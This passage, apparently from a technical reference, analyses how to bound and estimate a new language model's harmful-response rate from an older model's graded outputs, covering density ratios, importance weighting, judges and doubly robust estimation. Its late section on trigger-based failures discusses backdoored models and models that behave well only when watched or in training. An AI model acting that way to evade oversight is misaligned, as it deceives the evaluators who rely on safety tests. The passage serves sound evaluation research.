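Total variation distance can differ widely between cases with the same C∞. In best-of-N sampling with N = 20, a response can be selected only if it is among the 20 draws, so it is at most 20 times as likely as under the original model. C∞ is 20 here, as in the three-outcome example, but by Mroueh's formula the total variation distance from the original model can be as large as 0.81, more than 40 times the 0.019 in that example.

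KL and the chi-squared divergence can give more useful limits on the raw score's error. With labels of 0 and 1, writing the error as E_μ[(w − 1)(h − V(μ))] and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|V(π) − V(μ)| ≤ √(χ²(π‖μ) · V(μ) · [1 − V(μ)])

The example's chi-squared divergence is 0.364, so the error is at most 0.063. For KL, Mroueh uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits total variation to √(KL/2), or 0.146 here. This limit does not depend on how rare the failures are. Treating each model as a biased coin that lands on "harmful" or "harmless" gives a tighter limit. The KL divergence between the two coins cannot exceed the KL divergence between the full response distributions.

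| What the evaluator knows, besides V(μ) = 0.011 | Ceiling on V(π) |
|---|---|
| C∞, used to limit total variation | 0.961 |
| C∞, multiplied by V(μ) | 0.220 |
| KL, with Pinsker's inequality | 0.157 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.074 |
| KL, comparing two coins | 0.053 |
| Total variation distance | 0.030 |
| True value of V(π) | 0.025 |

How these ceilings rank depends on the example. If the reference failed once in 10,000 responses and the divergences were unchanged, C∞ · V(μ) would be 0.002, below the chi-squared ceiling of about 0.006. For very rare failures, a modest C∞ therefore gives a tighter bound than a small chi-squared divergence.

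C∞ is much less informative about how safe the target could be. Applying the ceiling to the harmless share of responses, 1 − V, gives the floor V(π) ≥ 1 − C∞[1 − V(μ)]. When C∞ is 20, this floor is above zero only if the reference fails more than 95% of the time. The target could be perfectly safe even if C∞ were barely above 1. If it replaced all of the reference's failures with safe responses, V(π) would be 0 and the largest ratio would be 1/0.989, or about 1.01.

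To get a useful floor for rare failures, the evaluator needs the largest value of the opposite ratio, μ/π. In the example this is 2, for harm A, so the target's failure rate must be at least 0.0055, half the reference's rate. The ceiling usually matters more for a release decision. But a developer who knows only C∞ would need other evidence to show that a safety problem in the old model has persisted in the new one.

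### Correcting the score with weights

Importance weighting applies the identity to a sample. For n independent responses from the reference, the estimate is

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ hᵢ

Each term has expected value E_μ[w·h], which equals V(π), so the estimate is unbiased. The evaluator doesn't have to generate responses from the target, but needs the target's probabilities for the reference's responses.

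In the example, graders would expect to find 100 cases of harm A and 10 of harm B among 10,000 reference responses. The raw score is 110/10,000, or 1.1%. With weights of 0.5 and 20, these cases count as 50 and 200, for an estimate of 250/10,000, or 2.5%. Four-fifths of this estimate comes from ten responses. If the sample contained seven cases of harm B instead of ten, the estimate would be 1.9%, and with 13 it would be 3.1%.

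C∞ limits this kind of variation. The variance of one weighted label satisfies

Var(w·h) ≤ E_μ[w²h²] = E_π[w·h²] ≤ C∞ · V(π)

The equality uses one factor of w to turn an average over the reference into an average over the target. The other factor of w is at most C∞, and h² is at most h because labels lie between 0 and 1. Dividing by n shows that the estimate's variance is at most C∞ · V(π)/n.

For 10,000 responses, the standard error is therefore at most 0.71 percentage points, and the actual figure is 0.63. The same number of graded responses from the target would give a standard error of 0.16 points. An evaluator would need more than 16 times as many reference responses to match that. The example's C2 of 1.36 does not reflect this loss of precision, because C2 comes mostly from safe responses, whose labels of zero add nothing to the estimate.

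Bernstein's inequality turns the limit on the variance into a limit on the error. It is a standard result about averages of independent, bounded quantities. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|V̂ − V(π)| ≤ √(2 C∞ V(π) ln(2/δ) / n) + C∞ ln(2/δ) / (3n)

For 95% confidence, the example's limit is 2.2 percentage points with 10,000 responses and 0.63 points with 100,000. The first term dominates in large samples and grows with the square root of C∞. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the fact that a weighted label lies between 0 and 20, gives a limit of 27 points for 10,000 responses.

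Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound proportional to the largest weight. Each weight is the product of the ratios for the two responses in a pair, so ratios of up to 20 for single responses could give weights of up to 400. Their task is also harder because they bound the error of a reward model fitted to the weighted data, which adds a term for how flexible that model is. The Bernstein bound is much tighter for a single average failure rate.

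The Bernstein bound contains V(π), which the evaluator doesn't know, but the evaluator can solve for it. Since weighted labels are never negative, a simpler inequality holds for the upper limit:

V(π) − V̂ ≤ √(2 C∞ V(π) ln(1/δ) / n)

Solving this for an estimate of 2.5% from 10,000 responses gives an upper limit of 4.9% at 95% confidence. Multiplying V(μ) by C∞ gave an upper limit of 22%, even with V(μ) known exactly. The weights help because they show which of the reference's failures become more common under the target.

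They do not help if graders find no failures. The estimate is then zero whatever the weights, and the inequality gives an upper limit of 1.2%. The simple ceiling gave 0.6% in the same situation, so the evaluator should use that.

None of these limits accounts for the bias from choosing the target with the same graded data, a bias Prinster and colleagues also warn about. Suppose an evaluator compares 20 candidates, each with a true failure rate of 2.5% and an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.63 points. The lowest of the 20 estimates would be about 1.3% on average, even though each estimate is unbiased. A simple remedy is to divide δ by the number of candidates, so that all 20 limits hold at once with 95% confidence. For an estimate of 2.5%, this raises the upper limit from 4.9% to 6.4%.

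These calculations also assume that no ratio exceeds 20, which is optimistic for the exact wording of long texts. Cao and colleagues observe that the variance of weights for whole sequences typically grows exponentially with length, so how useful reweighting is in practice depends on the weights real models produce.

### A judge with a known error on the reference

An evaluator who can sample from the target may prefer to run a judge on its responses. Its average score, E_π[g], is then off by E_π[h − g]. If graders have measured how often the judge is wrong on the reference's responses, the ratio limit carries this measurement over to the target:

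|V(π) − E_π[g]| ≤ E_π[|h − g|] = E_μ[w·|h − g|] ≤ C∞ · E_μ[|h − g|]

Suppose the judge correctly labels every wrong dose and every safe response but labels every false assurance (harm B) as safe. The reference gives one false assurance in 1,000 responses, so the judge is 99.9% accurate on the reference's responses. The target gives 20 in 1,000, and the judge misses them all. It reports a failure rate of 0.5% when the true rate is 2.5%, missing 80% of the target's harmful responses.

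The judge also gets the direction of the change wrong. The failure rate more than doubled, from 1.1% for the reference model to 2.5% for the new one, but the judge's scores put it at 1.0% for the reference model and half that for the new one.

The evaluator could have seen this possibility from the ratio limit. Multiplying the mean absolute error of 0.001 by the limit of 20 gives a maximum error of 0.02, and adding this to the judge's estimate of 0.005 gives an upper bound of 0.025. The true rate equals this bound because all of the judge's errors are on the response with the largest ratio.

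C2 gives a different limit on the judge's error, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

|V(π) − E_π[g]| ≤ √(C2 · E_μ[(h − g)²])

For the judge that misses harm B, the C2 limit is √(1.36 × 0.001), or about 0.037, which is weaker than the C∞ limit of 0.02. The C2 limit is better when small errors are spread over many responses. If a judge's score is off by 0.05 on every response, the C∞ limit on the average error on the target is 1.0, which gives no information, while the C2 limit is 0.058. An evaluator who knows both coefficients can use whichever limit is lower.

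Huang and colleagues use the C2 limit, up to a constant factor, to analyse Best-of-N sampling with an imperfect reward model. Here the judge also helps to create the target, because it picks the responses. With N = 20, Mroueh's formula allows a C2 of up to 10.3. A judge with a mean squared error of 0.001 could then have an average error of up to 0.10 on the selected responses, compared with at most 0.032 on the original ones. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss from Best-of-N keeps growing as N increases. They also prove that, for any method of choosing responses and any coefficient of at least 16 that the reference allows, there is a case where the loss is at least a quarter of √(C2 × mean squared error). Better selection therefore cannot, in general, remove this dependence on overlap.

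Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to safety in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. They train a cost model to score the harm in responses and combine it with a model that scores helpfulness. One of their theoretical results concerns a system that draws several responses and favours those with the best combined score. The result assumes that both models have a small mean squared error on the reference model's responses, and its bound includes the square root of that error multiplied by the square root of a coverage coefficient.

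They also had human experts review the cost model's verdicts on two language models' responses to the same 1,000 prompts. The cost model wrongly passed 56 unsafe responses from one model and 72 from the other, or 1.3 times as many. This increase is much smaller than the 20-fold increase in the example with false assurances, but the comparison does not test the bound because the researchers do not report density ratios between the two models.

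Limiting a judge's error on the target also requires measuring its error on the reference precisely. In a sample of 1,000 graded responses, the judge that misses harm B has a 37% chance of making no mistakes. Even then, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is 0.3%, and multiplying by 20 gives an upper limit of 6 percentage points on the target. Lowering this limit to half a point would require graders to check about 12,000 reference responses without finding a disagreement. This check would not be enough if the graders would label the same text differently depending on which model wrote it.

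Overlap therefore limits the error of a corrected estimate but guarantees little about the raw score. In the example, with a million graded responses from the reference, the Bernstein limit on the weighted estimate's error would fall to 0.2 percentage points, but the raw score would still be 1.4 points too low.

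## Reweighting sampled text in practice

In the three-outcome example, the weighted estimate was unbiased but needed more than 16 times as many graded responses as direct sampling from the target. Real responses are long texts, so the ratios between two models' probabilities vary far more than in this example. The usefulness of reweighting therefore depends on how fast the required sample grows as the models' output distributions become more different.

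### How many responses are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the required number of samples is roughly exp(KL). Since KL is an average log ratio, exp(KL) is a typical ratio. If most of the target's responses have ratios near 100, responses of that kind make up about 1% of the reference's output, so an evaluator needs at least a few hundred reference responses to see several of them.

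The rule is approximate. If the log ratio typically differs from its average by s nats, the log of the required sample size can be a few multiples of s above or below KL. Accuracy improves slowly beyond the threshold. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) derives an error rate from the theorem, under which halving the leading term of the error bound takes 16 times as many samples. Other measures of distance can also give minimum sample sizes. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, compared several and found that KL and the chi-squared divergence give sharper limits than total variation.

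For the three-outcome example, exp(KL) is 1.04, which suggests that reweighting needs almost no extra samples. But this version of the theorem concerns absolute error, and when the true failure rate is 0.025, even an estimate of zero is off by only 0.025. Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore prove a second version for rare events, where the error must be small relative to the true value. It replaces the target's whole distribution with the distribution of its failures.

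In the example, wrong doses (harm A) make up 20% of the target's failures and false assurances (harm B) make up 80%. Dividing these shares by the reference's probabilities of 0.010 and 0.001 gives ratios of 20 and 800. The average of the ratios' natural logarithms, weighted by the target's shares, is 5.95, so the threshold is about 380 reference responses. The same calculation for responses drawn from the target gives 40. By this measure, reweighting needs about ten times as many responses as direct sampling, which is closer to the factor of 16 calculated from the variance.

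Even a sample of 380 is too small to rely on. In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) found the exact condition for the estimate's relative error to shrink to zero as the problem gets harder. The sample must be much larger than the ratio of nearly every failure, not just a typical one. Four-fifths of the target's failures have a ratio of 800, so an evaluator needs several thousand responses. The gap is wider in the variation where the reference gives false assurances once in a million responses. There, the average logarithm gives a threshold of about 96,000, but most of the target's failures have a ratio of 800,000.

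Beh and colleagues also compare reweighting with direct sampling. If the reference model fails with probability q, the chance that n of its responses contain no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ, and in that case the weighted estimate is zero. Suppose the target model fails once in 1,000 responses and the reference once in 100,000. Then 10,000 responses from the target would contain about ten failures, while 10,000 from the reference would have about a 90% chance of containing none.

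Engineers who estimate rare failures by simulation usually sample from a distribution under which failure is common and reweight the results, which takes fewer samples than direct simulation. Reweighting also helps with harm A, which the reference produces twice as often as the target. For harm A alone, the weighted estimate has half the variance of direct sampling. Old data are therefore most useful when a successor fails in the same ways as its predecessor but less often, and least useful for detecting a new problem.

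Chatterjee and Diaconis consider variance a poor guide to sample size, because a few huge weights can dominate it even when the estimate is usually close to the truth. *Beyond exponential tilting* describes a case where the mean squared error is infinite but the KL threshold is finite. Their argument against variance is good when the responses with huge weights hardly affect the answer. In a safety evaluation, those responses may be the failures the evaluator is looking for, and then an estimate that is usually close in absolute terms may leave out most of the harm.

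### The cost of length

If tokens were independent, the C2 of a whole response would be the product of the C2 values of its tokens. A per-token value of 1.02, which describes two very similar models, would grow to about 20,000 over 500 tokens. For estimating an ordinary average over all responses, 10,000 reference responses would then be less informative than one response from the target.

KL adds up over tokens instead of multiplying. A per-token C2 of 1.02 corresponds to a KL of about 0.01 nats, or 5 nats over 500 tokens, which suggests that about exp(5), or 150, responses are needed. However, if each token is a choice between two about equally likely options, the log ratio of the whole response typically differs from its average by about 3 nats, so the number needed could be anywhere from under ten to a few thousand. Chatterjee and Diaconis work through a mathematically identical case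 with coin flips, in which the KL-based and variance-based thresholds both grow exponentially with length, and the variance-based one grows faster.

Most of the weights are also tiny. *Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which trains reasoning models on samples from other models, points out that a response's weight typically shrinks with its length, because most sampled tokens have a ratio below 1. In the 500-token example, the median weight would be about 0.006. Since the average must be 1, a small number of responses must account for nearly all of the total weight.

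Real tokens are not independent, and two related models may agree almost perfectly on most tokens and disagree on a few. The figure of 20,000 therefore illustrates how small differences accumulate, but it is not an estimate for any actual pair of models.

Landesberg and Narayan simulated how sequence length affects the error of reweighted estimates when the weights are exactly right. They drew sequences of 25 to 400 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000 and compared a reference with targets that differed from it by small, medium or large amounts. For the medium and large differences, the typical error of the weighted estimate rose from about 0.02 to about 0.5 as the sequences got longer. The error stayed near 0.01 when they used fresh samples from the target.

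In this simulation, the outcome depended only on the first token, and the other 399 tokens added noise to the weights. An evaluator who knew this could have used the first token's ratio as the weight, and the error would not have grown with length. In real responses, much of the difference between two models is also wording that doesn't affect harm, but the evaluator does not know in advance which differences matter. Sorting responses into kinds would help if harm depended only on the kind, but the evaluator would then need to know how often the target gives each kind of response, which normally requires sampling from it.

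### Effective sample size and rare harm

Evaluators commonly check importance weighting with the effective sample size (ESS), the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. ESS equals the number of responses when all weights are equal and is close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest. As the sample grows, ESS divided by the number of responses approaches 1/C2, which is 73% for the three-outcome example.

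Reweighting needs 16 times as many responses as direct sampling to estimate the failure rate, but an evaluator who saw the ESS of 73% might conclude that it needs only about 1.4 times as many. Like C2, ESS mostly reflects the safe responses, while the uncertainty about the failure rate comes almost entirely from harm B.

Reweighting is less reliable with small samples. The table shows what an evaluator would find in 1,000 reference responses if they contained the expected ten cases of harm A.

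| Cases of harm B in the sample | Probability | ESS | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 99.8% | 0.005 |
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 0.025 |
| 2 | 18% | 59% | 0.045 |
| 3 | 6% | 50% | 0.065 |

The true rate is 0.025. ESS is highest when the estimate leaves out 80% of the target's failures, and it drops to 73% when the estimate is exactly right. An evaluator who required an ESS above 90% would accept only the samples in the first row.

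The usual confidence interval fails in the same way. Without any cases of harm B in the sample, the weighted labels vary so little that the 95% interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.008, far below the true rate. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against judging convergence by the variance within the sample because the sample can be missing the responses that would reveal the true variance.

A better measure is the ESS of the harmful responses alone. In 10,000 reference responses, the 100 cases of harm A and 10 cases of harm B have an ESS of about 15.5, whereas direct sampling would give 250 failures of equal weight. Dividing 250 by 15.5 gives the factor of 16. But this measure also depends on the sample including harm B. In the first row of the table, the ten harmful responses all have the same weight, so their ESS is ten, the maximum possible.

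The average weight can reveal some missing responses, because its true value is 1. In the first row it is 0.981, and the shortfall of about 0.02 matches the share of the target's responses that the sample lacks. The other weights vary too little for chance to explain the gap. However, the average does not show whether the missing responses are harmful, and it would not reveal a failure that the target produces once in 10,000 responses. Many evaluators use self-normalised weights, dividing each weight by the average to make the estimate more stable. The average is then always 1, so the check no longer works.

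### A test with chatbots

The most direct test of reweighting on open-ended chatbot answers is Causal Judge Evaluation, a benchmark by Landesberg and Narayan. They took 5,000 opening questions from English conversations on Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. They dropped 39 because they could not get reliable probabilities for every model, leaving 4,961.

The reference was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation). The four targets were a clone of the reference run with a different random seed, the same model with a changed system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a model set up to give poor and confusing answers. Each of the five models answered every question. GPT-5 scored every answer for quality from 0 to 100, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano,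 a much cheaper model.

The study compared 13 estimators at five sample sizes and varied the share of answers that GPT-5 scored across five levels. It repeated each combination 50 times, for 16,250 runs in total. It calculated the weights by feeding each of the reference's answers through both models and adding up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.

| Target | Raw ESS | ESS after stabilisation |
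|---|---|---|
| Identical clone | 26.2% | 99.0% |
| Changed system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% |

For the three targets that really differed from the reference, the raw effective sample size (ESS) was only 20 to 35 answers out of 4,961. Changing the system prompt was enough to cause this, even with the same underlying model.

The clone's 26% points to a separate problem, because its weights should all have been 1, giving an ESS of 100%. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the drop to small inconsistencies in how the hosting service computes probabilities, including differences in rounding and how it splits text into tokens. Small errors are enough to cause this. If the errors in the log ratio were normally distributed, a typical error of 1.2 nats per answer would reduce ESS to 26%. Spread independently over 300 tokens, that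 is less than 0.07 nats per token. Landesberg and Narayan found only one hosting service that computed these probabilities reliably, and note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer this function for their chat models.

The researchers then stabilised the weights, which raised ESS above 80% for every target. Contrary to their expectation, this did not fix the estimates. Self-normalised raw weights put pairs of models in the right order 38% of the time and stabilised weights 47%, both below the 50% expected from chance. Scoring fresh answers from each target gave the right order 94% of the time with the calibrated judge and 91% without calibration.

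The stabilisation step produced the high ESS. It replaces the original weights with new ones that depend only on the judge's score and either never fall or never rise as the score increases. It then blends several versions of these weights, optionally including one in which every weight is 1, and chooses the blend with the least variance. By default it also caps the variance of the weights at 1. Because the weights average 1, this cap keeps ESS at or above 50%, however different the two models are.

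If every weight were 1, ESS would be 100% and the estimate for every target would be the reference's average. The results look much like this. Stabilisation cut the typical error from 0.160 to 0.025, close to the 0.022 to 0.026 for fresh answers. But these error figures exclude the unhelpful model, and the remaining targets all scored around 0.75. An estimator that gave them all nearly the same value would have small errors but could not rank them. The confidence intervals from stabilised weights contained the true value in 99% of runs, so they were not misleading, but they were too wide to be useful.

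The benchmark measures quality rather than safety. Every answer's quality score gives some information about the model, while most answers in a safety evaluation have a harm label of zero, and such rare harms would make reweighting harder. However, the benchmark's answers were open-ended, and Landesberg and Narayan accept that reweighting may still work for short outputs, near-identical models and choices among a few tools.

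### The proposed error floor

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with what they call coverage-limited efficiency, a lower limit on the standard error of any estimate that averages weighted outcomes:

SE ≥ σ · (α/√β) · √(1 + χ²) / √n

The limit applies to any chosen region of responses. Here α is the share of the target's responses that fall in the region, β is the reference's share, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two models within the region. The factor σ is the noise in the outcome for a fixed response, taken at the least noisy response in the region.

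Their practical check, target-typicality coverage, estimates β. They calculate each response's per-token surprisal under the target and define the region as all responses at or below the 90th percentile for the target's own responses, so α is 0.9 by construction. They advise against reweighting if less than 70% of the reference's responses fall in the region. The clone passed with 80%, while the changed prompt, the larger model and the unhelpful model failed with 49%, 19% and 26%.

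The check correctly separated the clone from the other targets, but poor coverage explains little of the floor. With these shares, the coverage term α/√β is between 1.3 and 2.1 for the three targets that failed, while Landesberg and Narayan report that the floor inflates those targets' standard errors by factors of 24 to 61. Nearly all of that inflation must come from the χ² term, which measures how uneven the weights are within the region, as the raw ESS does for the whole sample. The model with the changed prompt had the best coverage of the three but the largest inflation factor.

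The floor is uninformative for many safety scores because it is zero whenever σ is zero. σ is zero if harm is a fixed function of the text, as this reference has assumed throughout. It is also zero if graders disagree about some responses but always agree on one kind in the region, such as plain refusals, because σ is the noise at the least noisy response. The estimate can still be imprecise when the floor is zero, because Landesberg and Narayan drop the part of the variance that comes from differences between responses when they derive the limit. In the three-outcome example, that part is the whole variance, so the floor is zero even though the standard error with 10,000 reference responses is 0.63 percentage points.

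The typicality check also misses the problem in that example. The safe responses are the target's typical ones, and they make up 98.9% of the reference's output, far above the 70% threshold. The check misses the problem because, like ESS, it measures overlap on common responses, while the failure rate depends on rare ones.

### When the weights follow from a formula

Because the chatbot benchmark had both inaccurate weights and poor overlap, Landesberg and Narayan could not cleanly separate the two causes. Best-of-N sampling makes it possible to study poor overlap without inaccurate probabilities. Because the target keeps the highest-scoring of N responses from the reference, each response's weight follows from its rank. If a response scores higher than a share F of the reference's responses to the same prompt, and there are no ties, its weight is

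w = N · F^(N−1)

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, estimate these ranks from extra samples, without model probabilities. The estimated weights are correct on average and, like the true ones, never exceed N. With N = 256, a response that beats 99% of the others gets a weight of about 20, while one that beats half of them gets a weight near zero. Only about the top 2% of responses have weights above 1.

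They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with three small language models as references and two reward models for scoring. For each of 3,973 problems, they stored 512 responses and revealed the correctness of only one, using the other 511 only to rank it. They knew which stored responses were correct, so they could compare each estimate of the target's accuracy with the true value. They repeated this 500 times.

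With N = 1, every weight is 1 and the ESS is the full 3,973 problems. Raising N to 256 cut the ESS to about 25, and doubling N to 512 cut it to about 10. In theory, C2 for best-of-N without ties is N²/(2N − 1), or about 128 for N = 256, which implies an ESS of about 31, close to the observed 25.

At N = 256, the weighted estimates were almost unbiased, with average errors of at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the typical error in a single run was between 0.16 and 0.20, and the 95% confidence intervals were 0.63 to 0.74 wide, too wide to tell us much about the model's accuracy. An answer's text fully determines whether it is correct, so the floor proposed by Landesberg and Narayan would be zero in this experiment, yet the errors were large.

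Reweighting works much better when the target stays close to the reference. In a simulation with 4,096 logged responses, Schweisthal and colleagues obtained intervals about 0.10 wide at N = 8, where C2 is about 4. Reweighting can therefore work when the source of weights is reliable and the model changes modestly, but accurate weights alone were not enough at N = 256.

### Doubly robust estimation

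An evaluator with a judge can rely less on the weights. The simplest approach ignores them and averages the judge's scores over the target's responses. In *When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?*, Sun, Chan and colleagues (2024) describe the standard version, the direct method, which trains a predictor on the old data and applies it to the target's choices. They expect it to be accurate where the old data represent those choices well. To forecast where it will fail, they train several predictors and measure how much their predictions differ.

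A doubly robust estimate starts from the judge's average and corrects it with the reference's graded responses:

V̂ = (average of g over the target's responses) + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (hᵢ − gᵢ)

The last term is the judge's average error on the reference's responses, reweighted to match the target. The estimate is unbiased if either the weights or the judge is correct. With correct weights, the last term removes the judge's bias. A correct judge makes every hᵢ − gᵢ average to zero, so errors in the weights don't bias the estimate. If both are wrong, the estimate can be badly wrong.

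A judge improves precision most when it is reliable on the responses that the target gives much more often than the reference. Suppose the evaluator has 10,000 graded reference responses in the three-outcome example and enough judged target responses to know the first term exactly. If the judge misses every wrong dose but detects false assurances, its mistakes all have a weight of 0.5. The standard error then falls from 0.63 percentage points to 0.05, which is lower than the 0.16 points from grading 10,000 target responses. If the judge instead misses every false assurance, its mistakes all have a weight of 20 and the standard error stays at 0.63 points.

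In the experiments by Schweisthal and colleagues, the typical error at N = 256 was 0.04 to 0.10 with the doubly robust estimate, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 with weights alone. However, the doubly robust estimate's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in only 75% to 90% of runs, while those from weighting alone contained it in 92% to 95%. This is probably because, as in the three-outcome example where the interval was too narrow, a sample without the rare, heavily weighted errors does not show how large they can be.

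The direct method, which uses the predictor alone, had the smallest typical error in all six combinations of language model and reward model at N = 256. Its typical errors ranged from 0.01 to 0.10. But its intervals never contained the true value, because they were extremely narrow and didn't account for the predictor's bias. None of the three methods gave intervals that were both narrow and reliable.

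A predictor that was good enough for the mathematics problems can fail badly elsewhere. Schweisthal and colleagues simulated a predictor that overrated a few rare, poor responses that best-of-N tends to select. At N = 256, the direct method had a bias of 0.37, while the doubly robust estimate was almost unbiased. The doubly robust intervals were wider than those from weighting alone (0.46 against 0.38) because the predictor was wrong where the weights were large.

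In the chatbot benchmark, the correction did not improve the ranking of models. Doubly robust estimation with raw weights ordered pairs of models correctly 78% of the time, and stabilised weights raised this to 91%. When the judge's calibration also accounted for the length of each answer, the figure rose to 94.1%, but fresh answers scored with the same calibration reached 94.4% without weights. Landesberg and Narayan conclude that the doubly robust estimate depended on the judge's scores and that the old answers contributed mostly noise. They recommend scoring fresh answers with a calibrated judge by default, provided that a small graded sample confirms the calibration for each target.

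Evaluators need reliable intervals if they use them to make decisions. Schweisthal and colleagues tested a cautious rule that picks an N above 1 only if the lower end of a confidence interval shows an improvement over N = 1. In large samples, the rule should pick a worse setting at most 5% of the time. For one pair of models, N = 1 was the best choice, but with doubly robust estimates the rule picked a worse setting in 14% of runs, and in 33% when N could go up to 512. With weighting alone, it did so in 1% of runs. But weighting alone also gave wider intervals, which made the rule miss real improvements. With the better reward model and the same language model, larger N could raise accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. The rule gained 2.2 points with doubly robust estimates and 0.4 with weighting alone.

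## Failures the reference data do not show

Reweighting can only count failures that the sample contains. In the three-outcome example, the estimated failure rate was 0.5% instead of 2.5% because the sample did not include harm B. The reference model produces harm B once in 1,000 responses, so a larger sample would have corrected the estimate. But a larger sample will never contain a failure that the reference model cannot produce, and it is still very unlikely to contain one that the model produces once in a billion responses.

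### Two targets and one dataset

The limit follows from a short argument:

1. The evaluator has responses drawn from the reference, their harm labels and, at best, the target's probability of each response.
2. Two possible targets can assign the same probability to every response in that sample and still differ on responses outside it.
3. The data are then identical for both targets, so any method of estimation returns the same number for both.
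4. If one target gives harmless responses where the other gives harmful ones, their failure rates differ. The estimate is then wrong for at least one of them, by at least half the difference.

Suppose graders have read 10,000 reference answers to the question about two drugs, and two targets assign the same probabilities to every kind of answer in the sample. Harmful answers of these kinds make up 1% of each target's output. In another 2% of its output, one target reminds the user to read the leaflet, while the other tells the user to double a missed dose. The reference never gives either answer. The targets' failure rates are therefore 1% and 3%, but the sample gives the same estimate for both. An estimate of 2% is off by one percentage point for each target, and any other estimate is further off for one of them.

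The problem fades only slowly if the reference can produce the answers on which the targets differ. If those answers have a total probability of q under the reference, a sample of n responses contains none of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For two failure rates that differ by Δ, no method can guarantee an average error below

½ · Δ · (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is one in a million, 10,000 graded responses lower this limit by only 1%.

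An assumption about the density ratio can make it possible to tell the two targets apart. If C∞ is at most 20 and a target recommends a double dose in 2% of its answers, the reference must do so in at least 1 in 1,000. A sample of 10,000 reference answers would almost certainly include some of these, so finding none would rule out that target. A sampled response with a ratio of 50 would refute the assumption, but the sample cannot confirm it, because the ratios in doubt belong to responses outside the sample.

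### What log-probabilities add

An evaluator with access to the target's log-probabilities can limit how much the missing responses could add to the failure rate, because probabilities sum to 1. If the distinct responses in the sample account for 98% of the target's output, the missing ones account for 2% and can add at most two percentage points. This works for multiple-choice answers or a choice among a few tools, but not for long texts, where each exact wording has a tiny probability. If the target's log-probability averages −0.5 nats per token, a typical 200-token answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and a million such answers account for almost none of the output.

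Log-probabilities also cover tokens that the model did not choose, because a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) used this to estimate the probability that GPT-2 Small, an early language model, would produce a given token at least once in 50 tokens. For each ordinary sample, they added up the probabilities that the token would come next at each position, stopping once it had appeared. The average of these sums is an unbiased estimate of this probability. For the rarest events, with probabilities near one in a billion, the standard error was 0.74% of the estimate, although the token almost never appeared in the samples.

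That method works because the event is visible one token ahead. But whether medical advice is harmful usually depends on many tokens together, and a dangerous continuation may start from a prefix that no sample reached.

Sampling from the target narrows the gap further. If 10,000 target responses include none with a ratio above 1,000, the evaluator can be 95% confident that such responses make up less than 0.03% of the target's output. Ratios within that 0.03% could be any size, so C∞ remains unknown. Yang and colleagues warn for the same reason that observed weights, and the effective sample size calculated from them, provide no guarantee about unsampled paths.

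### A small divergence with a ratio of a million

A small KL divergence between two models can look reassuring. Suppose the reference produces some harm once in a billion responses and the target produces it once in 1,000, while the models are otherwise identical. The KL divergence is

0.001 · ln(0.001/10⁻⁹) + 0.999 · ln(0.999/(1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 0.0138 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.013 nats

This is less than a third of the 0.043 nats in the three-outcome example, but the largest ratio is a million rather than 20. On a service with a million conversations a day, the reference model would cause this harm about once in three years and the target model about 1,000 times a day. A sample of 10,000 reference responses has a one in 100,000 chance of including this harm.

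An exact KL does limit the target's failure rate. If the evaluator also knew that the reference fails once in a billion responses, comparing two biased coins would give a ceiling of 0.1%. But the KL for a long response easily reaches 0.5 nats, which raises the ceiling to about 3%.

### Failures behind a trigger

The hardest case is a target that gives harmful answers when the context contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference. On conversations without the trigger, the density ratios are all 1, KL is zero and the effective sample size is 100%. Running the target on new prompts can reveal the difference only if one of them contains the trigger.

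*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of an evaluator who tests a model on m random prompts, each containing the trigger with probability ε. The bound is proportional to (1 − ε)ᵐ, as in the argument about two targets. If mε is at most one sixth, testing reduces the bound by at most a sixth. For a trigger that appears in one test prompt in 100,000, testing 16,000 prompts would therefore reduce the bound by less than a sixth.

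A failure's trigger may be rare in testing but common later. If the trigger is a date, it appears in no conversation recorded before that date but may appear in every later one. Replaying old traffic also misses failures triggered by anything those users never tried.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, discuss a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training or in use, and behaves well only in training. They suggest testing it on a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input a nonzero probability, and then estimating the probability of a catastrophic output. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists this kind of estimation as an open problem because a system trying to subvert oversight may act harmfully only in the rare cases where supervision will fail to catch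 it.

It is sometimes possible to estimate an event's probability without an example of the event. Wu and Hilton mention SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the function's outputs as random. Wu and Hilton hope a model's internal activations could support similar estimates where a search for triggers would fail.

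### Reporting an interval

An evaluator who will not assume anything about missing responses can still report a range. Statisticians call this partial identification. The evaluator counts the target's uncovered responses once as harmless and once as fully harmful:

E_μ[w·h] ≤ V(π) ≤ E_μ[w·h] + U

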